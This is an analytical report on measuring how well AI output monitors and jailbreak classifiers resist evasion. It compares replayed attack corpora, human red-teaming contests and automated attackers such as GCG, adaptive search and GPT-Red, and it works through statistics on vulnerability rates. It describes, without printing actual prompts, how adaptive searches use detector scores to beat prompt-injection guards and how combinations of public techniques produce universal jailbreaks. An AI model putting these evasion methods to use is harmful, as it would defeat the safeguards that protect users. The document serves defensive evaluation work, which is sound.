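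The bias is worse if the corpus contains only successful attacks. Suppose monitors A and B each miss 10% of attacks, independently of each other. On a corpus containing only the attacks A missed, A misses 100% and B misses 10%, even though the two monitors are equally good.

Replay is still the best way to answer some narrower questions. Running the same exchanges through two versions of a monitor isolates the effect of the change, because the attackers, requests and answers stay the same. Replay takes little effort, so a developer can repeat it after every update to check that the monitor still catches what it did before. Cunningham and colleagues used replay to compare designs, then had people make new attacks on the complete systems. They warn that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead developers to overfit a limited set of test cases, and call periodic human red-teaming essential.

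Failing a test of known attacks is also more informative than passing one. The nonprofit FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), describes a test that combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The combinations were new, which made the test harder than replaying known attacks, but the techniques were all public, so the developers of Grok and Gemini could have found these weaknesses. FAR.AI calls the test a minimum standard and says that passing it does not make a model secure.

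### How quickly a detector goes out of date

Piet and colleagues built their dataset to measure drift, the gradual change in what users and attackers send. The dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The detector they trained reads only the prompt, so it is an input classifier, not an output monitor.

The timeline is partly a reconstruction. Most of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted prompts and voted on them. The researchers recovered 188 archived snapshots of the site and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Half the time, on average, they favoured prompts with the most votes, to imitate novices who use well-known prompts. Otherwise they favoured prompts that were gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. Votes are a reasonable guide to popularity, but they don't measure how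 often people used a prompt.

A detector trained on the first month of data and not retrained missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Over the whole test period, it missed an average of 4.2% with the false-positive rate held at 0.1%. Retraining every week reduced that average to 0.3%.

More surprisingly, the weekly retraining needed no new human labels. In self-training, the current detector labels each week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, and the researchers train the next detector on those labels as if they were correct. This worked as well as using the true labels, provided that the first detector had a full month of human-labelled data. With only one week, it did much less well:

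| False-negative rate at 0.3% false positives | First week labelled by people | First month labelled by people |
|---|---:|---:|
| No retraining | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| Weekly retraining on true labels | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels | 2.7% | 0.2% |

A detector that started from one week of labels and self-trained only once a month had a false-negative rate of 4.4%, hardly better than with no retraining. In a test of whether retraining could use less computation, a detector retrained only on the half of the data it classified with the least confidence missed 2.2% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly more than the 2.0% missed by a detector that never retrained.

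Self-training works when new attacks resemble old ones closely enough for the current detector to label them correctly. The researchers attribute their result to attacks changing this slowly. If the detector misses an attack, that attack enters the training data labelled as harmless, and the next version learns the same mistake. The small number of templates probably helped, because a jailbreak that appeared one week tended to return many times in later weeks, and the detector needed to recognise only some of the early copies to learn the rest.

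Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it, so their 0.3% figure reflects ordinary change in what people share. An output monitor might also drift at a different rate. It checks the model's answers, and harmful answers may change less than the prompts people use to get them, unless attackers start disguising the answers.

### Attacks that the corpus does not contain

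The researchers also tested the retrained detector on attacks from two automated methods, AutoDAN and GCG, that were absent from their data. This was in effect a split by strategy. The detector had missed 0.3% of familiar jailbreaks, but among the new attacks that produced harmful answers, it missed 90% of AutoDAN's and 86% of GCG's.

The second detector, called active monitoring, tests whether a suspected jailbreak also works with other harmful requests. When a prompt has produced a harmful answer, a language model separates the jailbreak from the request it carries. The system then combines the jailbreak with ten known harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the original prompt as containing a reusable jailbreak.

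Active monitoring caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the successful GCG attacks. On the ordinary data, it was less accurate than the retrained detector, missing 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate. It also needs ten extra answers for every suspicious prompt and is designed to ignore single-purpose jailbreaks. It is therefore better suited to finding new strategies for people to examine than to screening every user. Once an analyst has confirmed a new strategy, the developer can add examples of it to the training data.

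*Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) proposed a faster version of that last step. The developer takes a few examples of a new jailbreak, has a language model generate many similar ones, and trains the classifier on them instead of waiting for a large collection. This treats robustness as partly a matter of how quickly the developer responds. The approach still depends on somebody noticing the first few examples, which is hard when a successful evasion triggers no alert.

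### HaloGuard's weekly cycle

Lenin and colleagues run a permanent competition to keep collecting new examples. Each week, outsiders have four days to attack an AI agent guarded by an input classifier and HaloGuard 2.0. The developers spend the next three days sorting the successful attacks and retraining the guards. They remove near-copies and disallow attacks on the automated judge, so that attackers concentrate on the guards.

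Developers use each successful attack to train the guard they think should have stopped it. They train the input classifier on attacks with recognisably harmful prompts, and the output guard on those where the prompt looked acceptable but the answer turned harmful. A curator then marks where the harm begins and adds a safe answer to the same prompt, as in HaloGuard's earlier corrective training.

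This division keeps the training data tidy but wastes some of it. A successful attack has to get past both guards, so when a harmful prompt leads to a harmful answer, the output guard has made a mistake too. Under these rules it doesn't train on that mistake, so it may miss the same kind of answer again if an attacker later gets it with a better-disguised prompt.

The competition separately tracks answers that turn harmful late, answers that begin with a refusal and then comply, and answers in an unusual format or language. Lenin and colleagues publish no results from successive cycles, so the benefit of weekly retraining is still unmeasured for this output guard. They could measure it by saving each week's attacks and testing them on the previous week's guard before retraining, then having people attack the new version.

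### When the grader is wrong

All these error rates depend on a person, or more often a program, deciding which answers were harmful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated graders with human judgments on two sets of answers. One set contained 400 answers, including refusals. The other contained 330 answers that weren't outright refusals, and people had judged 73 of them to be successful jailbreaks.

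The most accurate grader, JADES, breaks a harmful question into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, much as rubric grading does. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on the first set and 95.2% on the second. The second most accurate, StrongReject, checks whether the model refused, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. It agreed with the labels 89.5% of the time on the first set and 93.0% on the second. JailbreakBench's grader, which uses a language model to give a single verdict, agreed with the labels on 85.5% of the second set.

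A grader that called every answer a failure would have scored almost as high as that last figure, because 78% of the answers in the second set were failures. People agreed with only 64.7% of the successes that JailbreakBench's grader reported. By my calculation from Mu's figures, that grader reported about 85 successful jailbreaks and JADES reported about 77, where people had found 73. JailbreakBench's grader counted about 30 failures as successes and about 18 successes as failures, so its errors partly cancelled out in the total.

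False positives matter most when true successes are rare, as they are with a good monitor. Suppose a monitor lets through 1,000 answers, of which only ten are usable and harmful. A grader with JADES's false-positive rate on the second set, 3.9%, would wrongly count about 39 of the other 990 as successes. Even if it also counted all ten real ones, it would report 49, nearly five times the true number. It therefore helps to filter out plain refusals first, and people should read the apparent successes. Reading 49 answers is manageable, but checking for successes the grader missed is harder because the analyst has to sample from the other 951.

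Mu ran five of the graders on the same language model, an "uncensored" one that was less likely to refuse to read harmful text. This made the comparison of methods fairer, but the graders might perform differently with the models their developers chose. Both sets of answers are in English. The developers of JADES built the first set, which could have given JADES an advantage there, but it also came top on the second, which a rival grader's developers built. The human labels aren't perfect either, since agreement among the three people who labelled each answer in the first set was high but not complete.

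### Scoring conversations and severity

In a research paper published on November 13, 2026, Anthropic criticised safety tests that rely on single prompts and refusal rates, Business Standard reports. The company recommends judging the whole conversation and failing a model that gives an inappropriate response at any point. It also wants tests to count unnecessary refusals, so that a model can't do well by refusing every question on a sensitive subject.

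The same system looks worse when it is scored by conversation rather than by response. If each response had a 1% chance of being harmful and the chances were independent, about 9.6% of ten-response conversations would contain at least one harmful response. Both figures are correct, but a developer who compared this year's failure rate per conversation with last year's rate per response would wrongly conclude that the system had become worse.

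Stored conversations are also poorly suited to this kind of scoring because the attacker's later messages are fixed, even if the new monitor blocks the second answer and a real person would have tried something else. Anthropic recommends having an AI model play the user and respond to each answer, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The result then depends on how well the simulated user imitates a determined person.

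According to Business Standard, Anthropic also warns that automated judges may miss harmful information or give higher scores to long answers or to models from their own developer. A judge might pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning. In a test of an output monitor, that mistake would make the monitor look better than it is, while the false positives in Mu's study would make it look worse. The paper's advice to use new and varied test questions also applies to evasion corpora, because a classifier may have been trained on any public attack.

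The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a way of rating how much each successful jailbreak matters. So far it covers only jailbreaks for cyberattacks. As Kumari, in *Explained*, and Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describe it, the framework gives a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

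- capability gain, or how much it lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools allow
- capability scope, or how many kinds of task it works for
- ease of deployment, or how easily someone can use it
- ease of discovery, or how easily others can find it

The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood, and together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain also sets limits on the rating, so a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools can't rank highly just because it is easy to use. A score of 3 for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards.

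Weighting misses by severity could reverse the ranking of two monitors. Suppose one misses ten jailbreaks that each reveal only information any search engine would find, and the other misses a single universal jailbreak that restores the model's full ability to carry out cyberattacks. The second monitor's weakness is far more serious, even though its miss rate is lower.

An analyst applying the framework to an evasion corpus would first have to group the exchanges by strategy, because each score applies to a jailbreak rather than a single answer. To score ease of discovery, the analyst would also need information such as how many people found the strategy independently and how long they took. The scores also go out of date, because the Forum compares each jailbreak with the tools available at the time. A jailbreak could lose its rating once freely available models offer the same help, so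 comparing results from different years would require rescoring the older jailbreaks.

Anthropic had published its own early draft of a severity framework when it redeployed Fable 5. SecurityBrief UK describes a scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4 based on four measures, including capability gain and its breadth. A shared scale could help with disputes between developers and the people who report jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that AI companies listen to outside researchers but contest the severity of their findings and decide alone when to update safeguards. Gleave has a stake because he leads FAR.AI, which reports such findings, but so do companies when they rate weaknesses in their own products. The Forum is taking comments on its first version until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the ratings before then.

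## How do adaptive attackers differ from human users?

An evasion corpus contains the attempts people made before they ran out of time, interest or ideas. Some of those people are adaptive attackers, so it is clearer to contrast people typing into a chat window with automated optimisers.

An optimiser proposes an attack, scores it, revises it and repeats. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats human red-teaming as the same loop, with a person carrying out most of the steps. The two loops differ in what information goes into them, how many times they run and what makes them stop.

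| | Ordinary user | Human red-teamer | Automated optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | An answer | A prize or a reportable weakness | The highest score under a scoring rule |
| Attempts | Usually a few | Often hundreds | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands |
| Feedback | The reply, or a notice of a block | The reply, often with a pass-or-fail verdict | A score for each attempt |
| Knowledge of the defence | What refusals and blocks suggest | Sometimes a description of the system | Anything from none to full access to its internals |
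| Variety | Low for one person, higher across many | Higher across a group with different skills | Depends on the training, and can shrink |
| Readability | Mostly ordinary language | Ordinary language, sometimes with codes | Anything from natural prose to gibberish |
| Persistence | Often gives up after a refusal | Stops when the time or the reward runs out | Stops when the budget runs out |

### Goals, feedback and knowledge

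An optimiser maximises its score, and a high score does not always mean a real evasion. One of the automated attackers built by Nasr and colleagues learned to raise its score by exploiting a known quirk of language models, so the higher score was not evidence about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all the attacks by hand. People do much the same when money depends on a rubric. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, for example, participants collected points with very long answers. An ordinary user has no score to maximise and usually wants only the answer.

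Organisers of red-teaming exercises also give people and automated agents different instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares instructions from earlier exercises. Instructions for people tend to be long, focus on a particular subject and call for expertise, and the participants usually work through a chat interface. Instructions for automated agents tend to target harm in general and give the agent access to many kinds of system through an API. Some of the difference between human and automated attack data therefore comes from the instructions.

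Feedback matters more to a program than to a person, who can guess why an attempt failed. If the only feedback is pass or fail, a program can't tell which failures came closer to succeeding, and Nasr and colleagues note that its search becomes essentially random. They gave their search program the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, and had another language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. Users of a commercial chatbot see at most that a monitor has blocked them. Hiding the score should slow a search program, although the target model's replies still give some indication of progress.

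Knowing how the defence works also helps an attacker. MELON, one of the defences in the study, runs an AI agent a second time with a dummy task that the attacker should not know about, and compares the agent's actions in the two runs. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% with full details.

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between attackers who see only a classifier's decision, those who also know what questions it answers, and those who buy access to it and practise in private. Most chatbot users see only the decision. Even private practice does not guarantee success. In a test on harmful prompts, an adaptive search with that kind of access succeeded on 5 of 50 requests against JEV, a commercial classifier, and on 11 of 50 against GPT-6 Astra as a judge. The researchers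 say the difference could be due to chance.

The search ran about eight times faster against JEV, which answers in 0.7 seconds. The language models in the comparison took 4 to 24 seconds. A fast monitor is convenient for users, but it also lets an attacker make more attempts per hour.

Optimisers vary widely in how many attempts they need. GCG, an older method, makes 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to optimise a 20-token passage, which is often gibberish. Nasr and colleagues' search program made at most 800 queries per task and wrote readable text. For comparison, participants in the 2025 Gray Swan contest on hidden instructions averaged about 585 chats each over the whole event.

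An operator therefore can't assume that a readable attack came from a person, and a filter for gibberish would miss most of what the newer programs write. The search program's attacks also used familiar encodings, languages, formats and disguises, and at a glance the researchers noticed no completely new strategy. Optimisation seems to help mainly by fitting a known kind of attack closely to a particular defence.

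### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In an October 2025 study that later appeared at USENIX Security, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations examined 12 recent defences. The developers had tested these defences on fixed sets of past attacks, or with optimisers that weren't adapted to the defence, and had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

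Of the 12 defences, three add instructions to the model's prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four are separate detectors, and two rely on information hidden from the attacker. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. They also followed each defence's original tests, so the success rates can't be used to rank the defences.

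Of the 12, the four detectors are the most similar to an output monitor. The researchers tested all four in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an AI agent reads text that an attacker has tampered with. The results below are for an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Detector | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
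|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% of the time against PIGuard. A static test would have been most misleading for PIGuard, which stopped the fixed attack every time. PIGuard resisted the search better than the other detectors, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a detector. Anthropic's 2024 prototype had a similar advantage and also blocked a lot of harmless traffic. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep even this much robustness at an acceptable false-positive rate.

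PromptGuard, by contrast, left the agent almost as useful as before. But it barely reduced the success of the fixed attack, so the adaptive search had little to overcome.

A fixed attack can also make a system with no detector look secure. When the agent ran on GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the fixed attack never succeeded, but the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time.

### People and search on the same tasks

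The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and actions and received an automatic verdict on each submission, but they did not know that some of the systems had defences. Participants earned more points for shorter attacks, whereas the search program was not designed to favour them.

At least one person succeeded on every challenge, including the 29 that the search program also attempted. The search program succeeded on 20 of those (69%).

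In the 100% figure, a task counts as beaten if any participant beat it. Usually a few hundred people tried each task, while the search had a single run. If 500 people each had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of them would succeed about 99% of the time. More runs would probably help the search too, since the researchers report that its results varied a lot between runs. If one run had a 30% chance of beating a task, ten independent runs would have a 97% chance of beating it at least once.

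The gap is much smaller when the search is compared with individuals. Only three participants attempted all 29 tasks. The best of them succeeded on 75%, roughly two tasks more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

Nasr and colleagues give further reasons why human attackers and automated search are hard to compare. Contestants range from experts to beginners, and some submit the same thing repeatedly, so the average understates how strong the best contestants are. Comparing the number of attempts is also unfair, because a program may make far more attempts than a person and still finish sooner. People also spend more effort on some tasks than on others, whereas the search had the same maximum budget for each.

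The contest's own results show that human success rates can be a misleading measure of a defence. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard. The rate was higher with PromptGuard for five of the six models in that challenge. A detector is unlikely to make an agent easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who attempted each version and how much practice they had had.

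### Do the results apply to output monitors?

The four detectors mostly screened for prompt injection in the model's input, so applying these results to output monitors is an inference.

Part of that inference is sound. Detectors and output classifiers are both trained neural networks, and an attacker who can revise a text in response to a score has a good chance of finding a version that the network scores wrongly. Nasr and colleagues' attacks also kept working against several safeguards combined. The gap between the static and adaptive results came largely from how developers had tested their defences, and anyone who tests an output monitor only by replaying old attacks is making the same mistake.

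The success rates are less likely to carry over to output monitors. In a prompt injection, the attacker writes the text that the detector reads, and that text can look harmless because it only has to trigger an action. To evade an output monitor, the attacker has to get the model to write the text, which must still contain usable harmful information. Disguising this information usually makes it less accurate, as Claude Opus 4's exam scores showed.

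Most of the detectors are also much weaker than Anthropic's output classifiers, which are fine-tuned from modern language models. Three of the four are based on BERT, an early and small language model, and the fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The study is good evidence that an output monitor with excellent results on static tests may be far weaker than it looks, but it does not estimate how often an adaptive attacker would evade such a monitor.

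### GPT-Red against human contestants

Automated attackers have improved since 2025. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., July 2026) describes a model of the same name that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. GPT-Red attacks a varied group of models while they train to resist it, so it has to find new attacks as the old ones stop working. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and the researchers say this makes it the largest documented safety training run.

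Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from the Gray Swan contest that Dziemian and colleagues described, with GPT-5.1 as the target. They replaced the human attacks with new ones written by models. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human average when it wrote one attack without testing it. It did better when it could test attacks on the target first. GPT-Red had the highest average success rate and substantially outperformed the human red-teamers.

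This seems to reverse the 2025 result, but the two studies made different comparisons. OpenAI compared average success rates, whereas Nasr and colleagues compared their search program with the best result from several hundred people. The search program might also have beaten an average contestant, since it beat two of the three people who attempted every task. Wallace and colleagues also warn that their result does not mean GPT-Red is universally better, because people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it does not cover.

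The training clearly helped GPT-Red persist on hard tasks. The researchers gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 ten tasks in which an attacker tries to steal data from a coding agent, and let each carry lessons from one attempt to the next. The two made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding new successes as it used more computing power. People's success rates on easy tasks may reveal little about what a persistent attacker could do on hard ones.

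OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, then tested the new model against both stored human attacks from the contest and fresh attacks by GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 resisted all the replayed human attacks; one apparent success turned out to be a grading error. GPT-Red's fresh attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time, but the replay alone would have suggested that no successful attacks remained. An unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often than GPT-Red, which GPT-5.6 had trained against.

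GPT-Red had less training on the attacks that matter most for output monitoring, which are jailbreaks that elicit forbidden content and attacks spread over several messages. The test with fresh attacks also left out system-level safeguards. GPT-Red's success therefore shows what an optimiser can now do against a model's own resistance to injected instructions, but not how well it would do against a separate classifier that reads the model's answers.

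### How optimisation affects variety

An attacker needs only one strategy that works, so training an attacker to succeed can make its attacks more alike. This is a drawback for a developer who wants to use the attacks as test or training data. In early experiments with a single defending model, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training against many defenders reduced the problem. When they trained an attacker against nine models, the attacks it found for one model often failed on the others, which suggests it had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

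Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the loss of variety directly in a study from November 2026. A small open model attacked another small model, and both received further training in each of 12 rounds. At regular points, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava then used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and calculated:

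variety retained = Σ d(trained attacker) / Σ d(untrained attacker)

Here d is the average distance between attacks written for the same request, and the sums run over requests. A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were before training. In one of three runs, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137 by the last training checkpoint, so the attacker kept about 60% of its original variety.

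In separate checks after round 12, the three runs had retained 61% to 63%. The attacker's first attack worked on at most 4% of the requests before training and on 58% to 85% after round 12.

In two of the runs, variety rose before it fell, once reaching 166% of its starting level. A developer who stopped training early could have had a more varied attacker than the original, though a less successful one.

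Tava also found that the attacks had grown longer, and longer attacks tended to be closer together even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss fell to between 28% and 32%. The uncertainty ranges exclude zero, but they include losses below 25%, the threshold Tava had set for a clear reduction. Some narrowing therefore appears real, but its size is uncertain.

Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals rose from 14% of successful attacks in the first three training updates to 63% in the last three. The share in the last update ranged from 32% in one run to 79% in another. An automatic method labelled the attacks, and nobody checked the labels by hand. The students in Rome also relied heavily on role-play and fictional or harmless framing. An optimiser that narrows its attacks may therefore end up with a tactic that people already favour.

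The study has other important limits. Tava ended training after seeing that variety had fallen below the threshold in every run, which may make the loss look more certain than it is. Tava also never scored the attacker on the test requests set aside for a final check. The attacks were single messages between two small models, with no output monitor. The study had no human attackers, so it can't show whether the trained attacker was less varied than people, only that it became less varied than its untrained version.

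*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) reports a more mixed result. The most successful trained attacker succeeded 85% of the time on the kinds of goals it had trained on, compared with 34% for the untrained model. The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied on average, but among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks. Rewarding variety directly sometimes improved both variety and success on unfamiliar goals, but it made training less stable and some runs collapsed.

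Loss of variety among attacks is a common risk of optimisation, though developers can partly control it. This risk is a reason to keep collecting human attempts even if a program has a higher success rate. A few hundred people with different backgrounds may expose several weaknesses in a monitor, while a program can use all its attempts on one weakness.

### Random and expert-guided combinations

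FAR.AI's tests from July 2026 show how much human knowledge can add to an automated search. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit tried 1,500 combinations of public techniques on each model. Software assembled 1,000 of them at random, and experts guided the choice of the other 500. FAR.AI counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

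| Model | From 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert-guided ones were universal jailbreaks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. Expert guidance raised the yield about 12-fold on Grok and 26-fold on Gemini. The expert-guided jailbreaks were also much more likely to work in three or more subjects. However, the experts may have built many of their combinations around the same few ideas, so the 385 jailbreaks may exploit a smaller number of separate weaknesses.

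The dollar figures cover only the random search run with FAR.AI's own software and don't include an expert's time. For the two models where the search found nothing, the figure is a statistical lower limit. Costs vary by subject, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost for Grok's weakest subject at $24.

FAR.AI credits the results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to several independent layers of protection, which an attack has to defeat all at once. It tested each company's safeguards as a whole, so the results can't show how much an output monitor contributed. FAR.AI also checked only whether the safeguards failed, not how useful the answers would be to an attacker, so some of the jailbreaks it found may not count as evasions in the sense used here.

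The test is also less demanding than an adaptive attack, because this version of FAR.AI's standard leaves out more complex, dynamic attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that automated methods blur the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking, and FAR.AI's test is close to a benchmark. An adaptive attacker would study why the combinations failed on Claude Fable 5 and revise them, or switch to Grok 4.5.

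### People working with automated tools

People played a large part in most of the attacks described here as automated. Nasr and colleagues chose a method for each defence, decided how to score the attempts and checked the successes. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red responds well to high-level guidance about which strategies to use. Nasr and colleagues also point out that attackers in ordinary computer security routinely use automated tools, but people still devise most new attacks.

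A small study suggests how people and software might divide the work. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes software that rewrites a red-teamer's prompt from the point of view of an invented character. Among its 11 participants, those who edited the software's suggestions more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more characters had fewer (−0.68). With so few participants, the size of these correlations is very uncertain. More skilled or determined participants may also have edited more, which could explain the first correlation.

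Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system is a real output monitor, and experts outside its bounty used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks that the bounty participants had missed. The tools may not fully explain the difference, since the experts may also have had more skill or spent longer on the problem. Either way, a developer who relied on the bounty alone would have overestimated the monitor's robustness.

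More time can make a similar difference, even if the attacker's method stays the same. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Davies reports that expert testers found jailbreaks in every system they examined. Over six months, the time they needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. That is a large improvement, but a one-hour test would have recorded the safeguards that took 7 hours to break as completely successful.

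Automated tools also change which human ideas are worth pursuing. Suppose a person has a strategy that evades a monitor once in 200 attempts on average. If the attempts are independent, the strategy has only about an 18% chance of working at least once in 40 tries, so the person will probably drop it. A program that tried the same strategy 2,000 times would succeed ten times on average and would almost certainly succeed at least once.

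The person's 40 failures would go into the evasion corpus, and an analyst could easily take them as evidence that the monitor stops this strategy. A developer can check whether it does by having a program generate and test variations on failed human strategies, starting with the attempts that came closest to the monitor's threshold.

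## What can be estimated from human evasion data?

If all 40 attempts with a strategy fail, its success rate is unlikely to be high, and an analyst can calculate how high it could still be. But 40 failures are too few to tell whether the strategy never works or works once in 200 tries. Analysts can make similar calculations about the vulnerabilities that red-teamers report, the strategies nobody has used yet and the time an attack takes. Each calculation depends on assumptions that human attackers partly violate.

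### How often do red-teamers find a serious vulnerability?

Cunningham and colleagues compared their four systems mainly by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per red-teaming query, because some systems received far more testing than others. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight target questions, each with at least half the rubric score of a model without safeguards.

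The counts are small, so luck matters a great deal. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, the number found follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k vulnerabilities) = e^(−λ) · λᵏ / k!

Here λ is the expected count, the true rate multiplied by the number of queries. A 95% interval excludes values of λ that would make the observed count very surprising. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system. They would have had less than a 2.5% chance of finding any if λ were below 0.025, and less than a 2.5% chance of finding one or fewer if it were above 5.57. Dividing both limits by 198,000 queries gives a rate between 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand queries.

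| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe with text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The final system's estimated rate is just over a quarter of the oldest system's, but its interval is wide enough to include the oldest system's rate. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so testing the difference directly is better.

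Red-teamers found 14 high-risk vulnerabilities in these two systems together. The final system received 198,000 of the 893,000 queries, or 22%. If the systems were equally vulnerable, each of the 14 would have had a 22% chance of turning up in the final system, and the probability that at most one did would be:

0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15

A gap this large in the final system's favour would therefore appear by chance about 15% of the time. The final system may well be the most robust of the four, but the counts aren't enough to establish the ranking.

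Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. The same test on these pooled counts gives a probability of about 0.045, which is modest evidence that the newer designs are better as a group. That evidence would be stronger if the pooling had been planned before anyone saw the counts. More testing would also help. If red-teamers had sent the final system four times as many queries and found four vulnerabilities, the probability in the original comparison would have been about 0.013.

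The calculation treats every query as a separate chance to find a vulnerability, but one person may send thousands of queries while developing a single attack, then report several versions of it. Suppose the 13 vulnerabilities in the oldest system came from only five independent ideas. Comparing five with one, instead of 13 with one, would raise the probability from 0.15 to 0.60, which leaves little evidence of a difference. An analyst with the full records could count each independent idea once, and could resample whole participants instead of single queries to see how much the result depends on a few people.

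The rules also changed between the second system and the third. Participants in the earlier rounds spent API credits on their queries, and later participants did not. Free queries encourage people to send more of them per idea, which lowers the rate per query even if the monitor is no stronger. Cunningham and colleagues also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, so some participants may not have bothered to report an attack that answered six. But the top reward rose to $35,000 and participants received practice questions with their rubrics, which probably made the later rounds more productive. Nobody can tell from the counts which effect was larger.

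Even the number of queries depends on a judgment about which users to count. The researchers counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because some people might have joined the programme to use the model for other purposes. This threshold is sensible, but it could also exclude queries from a skilled attacker who rarely triggered the classifier.

### What do zero successes rule out?

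If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a strategy fails in all n independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 40 failures and no successes, the bound is about 7%, so the record is easily compatible with a strategy that works once in 200 tries.

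In FAR.AI's tests, none of 1,000 random combinations of public techniques was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 10,000 such combinations would find 30 universal jailbreaks on average. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but FAR.AI would have had to test 30,000 combinations without a success to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

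The rule suits this test fairly well because software picked the combinations at random. The bound applies to other random combinations of the same techniques, but not to attacks that someone designs deliberately.

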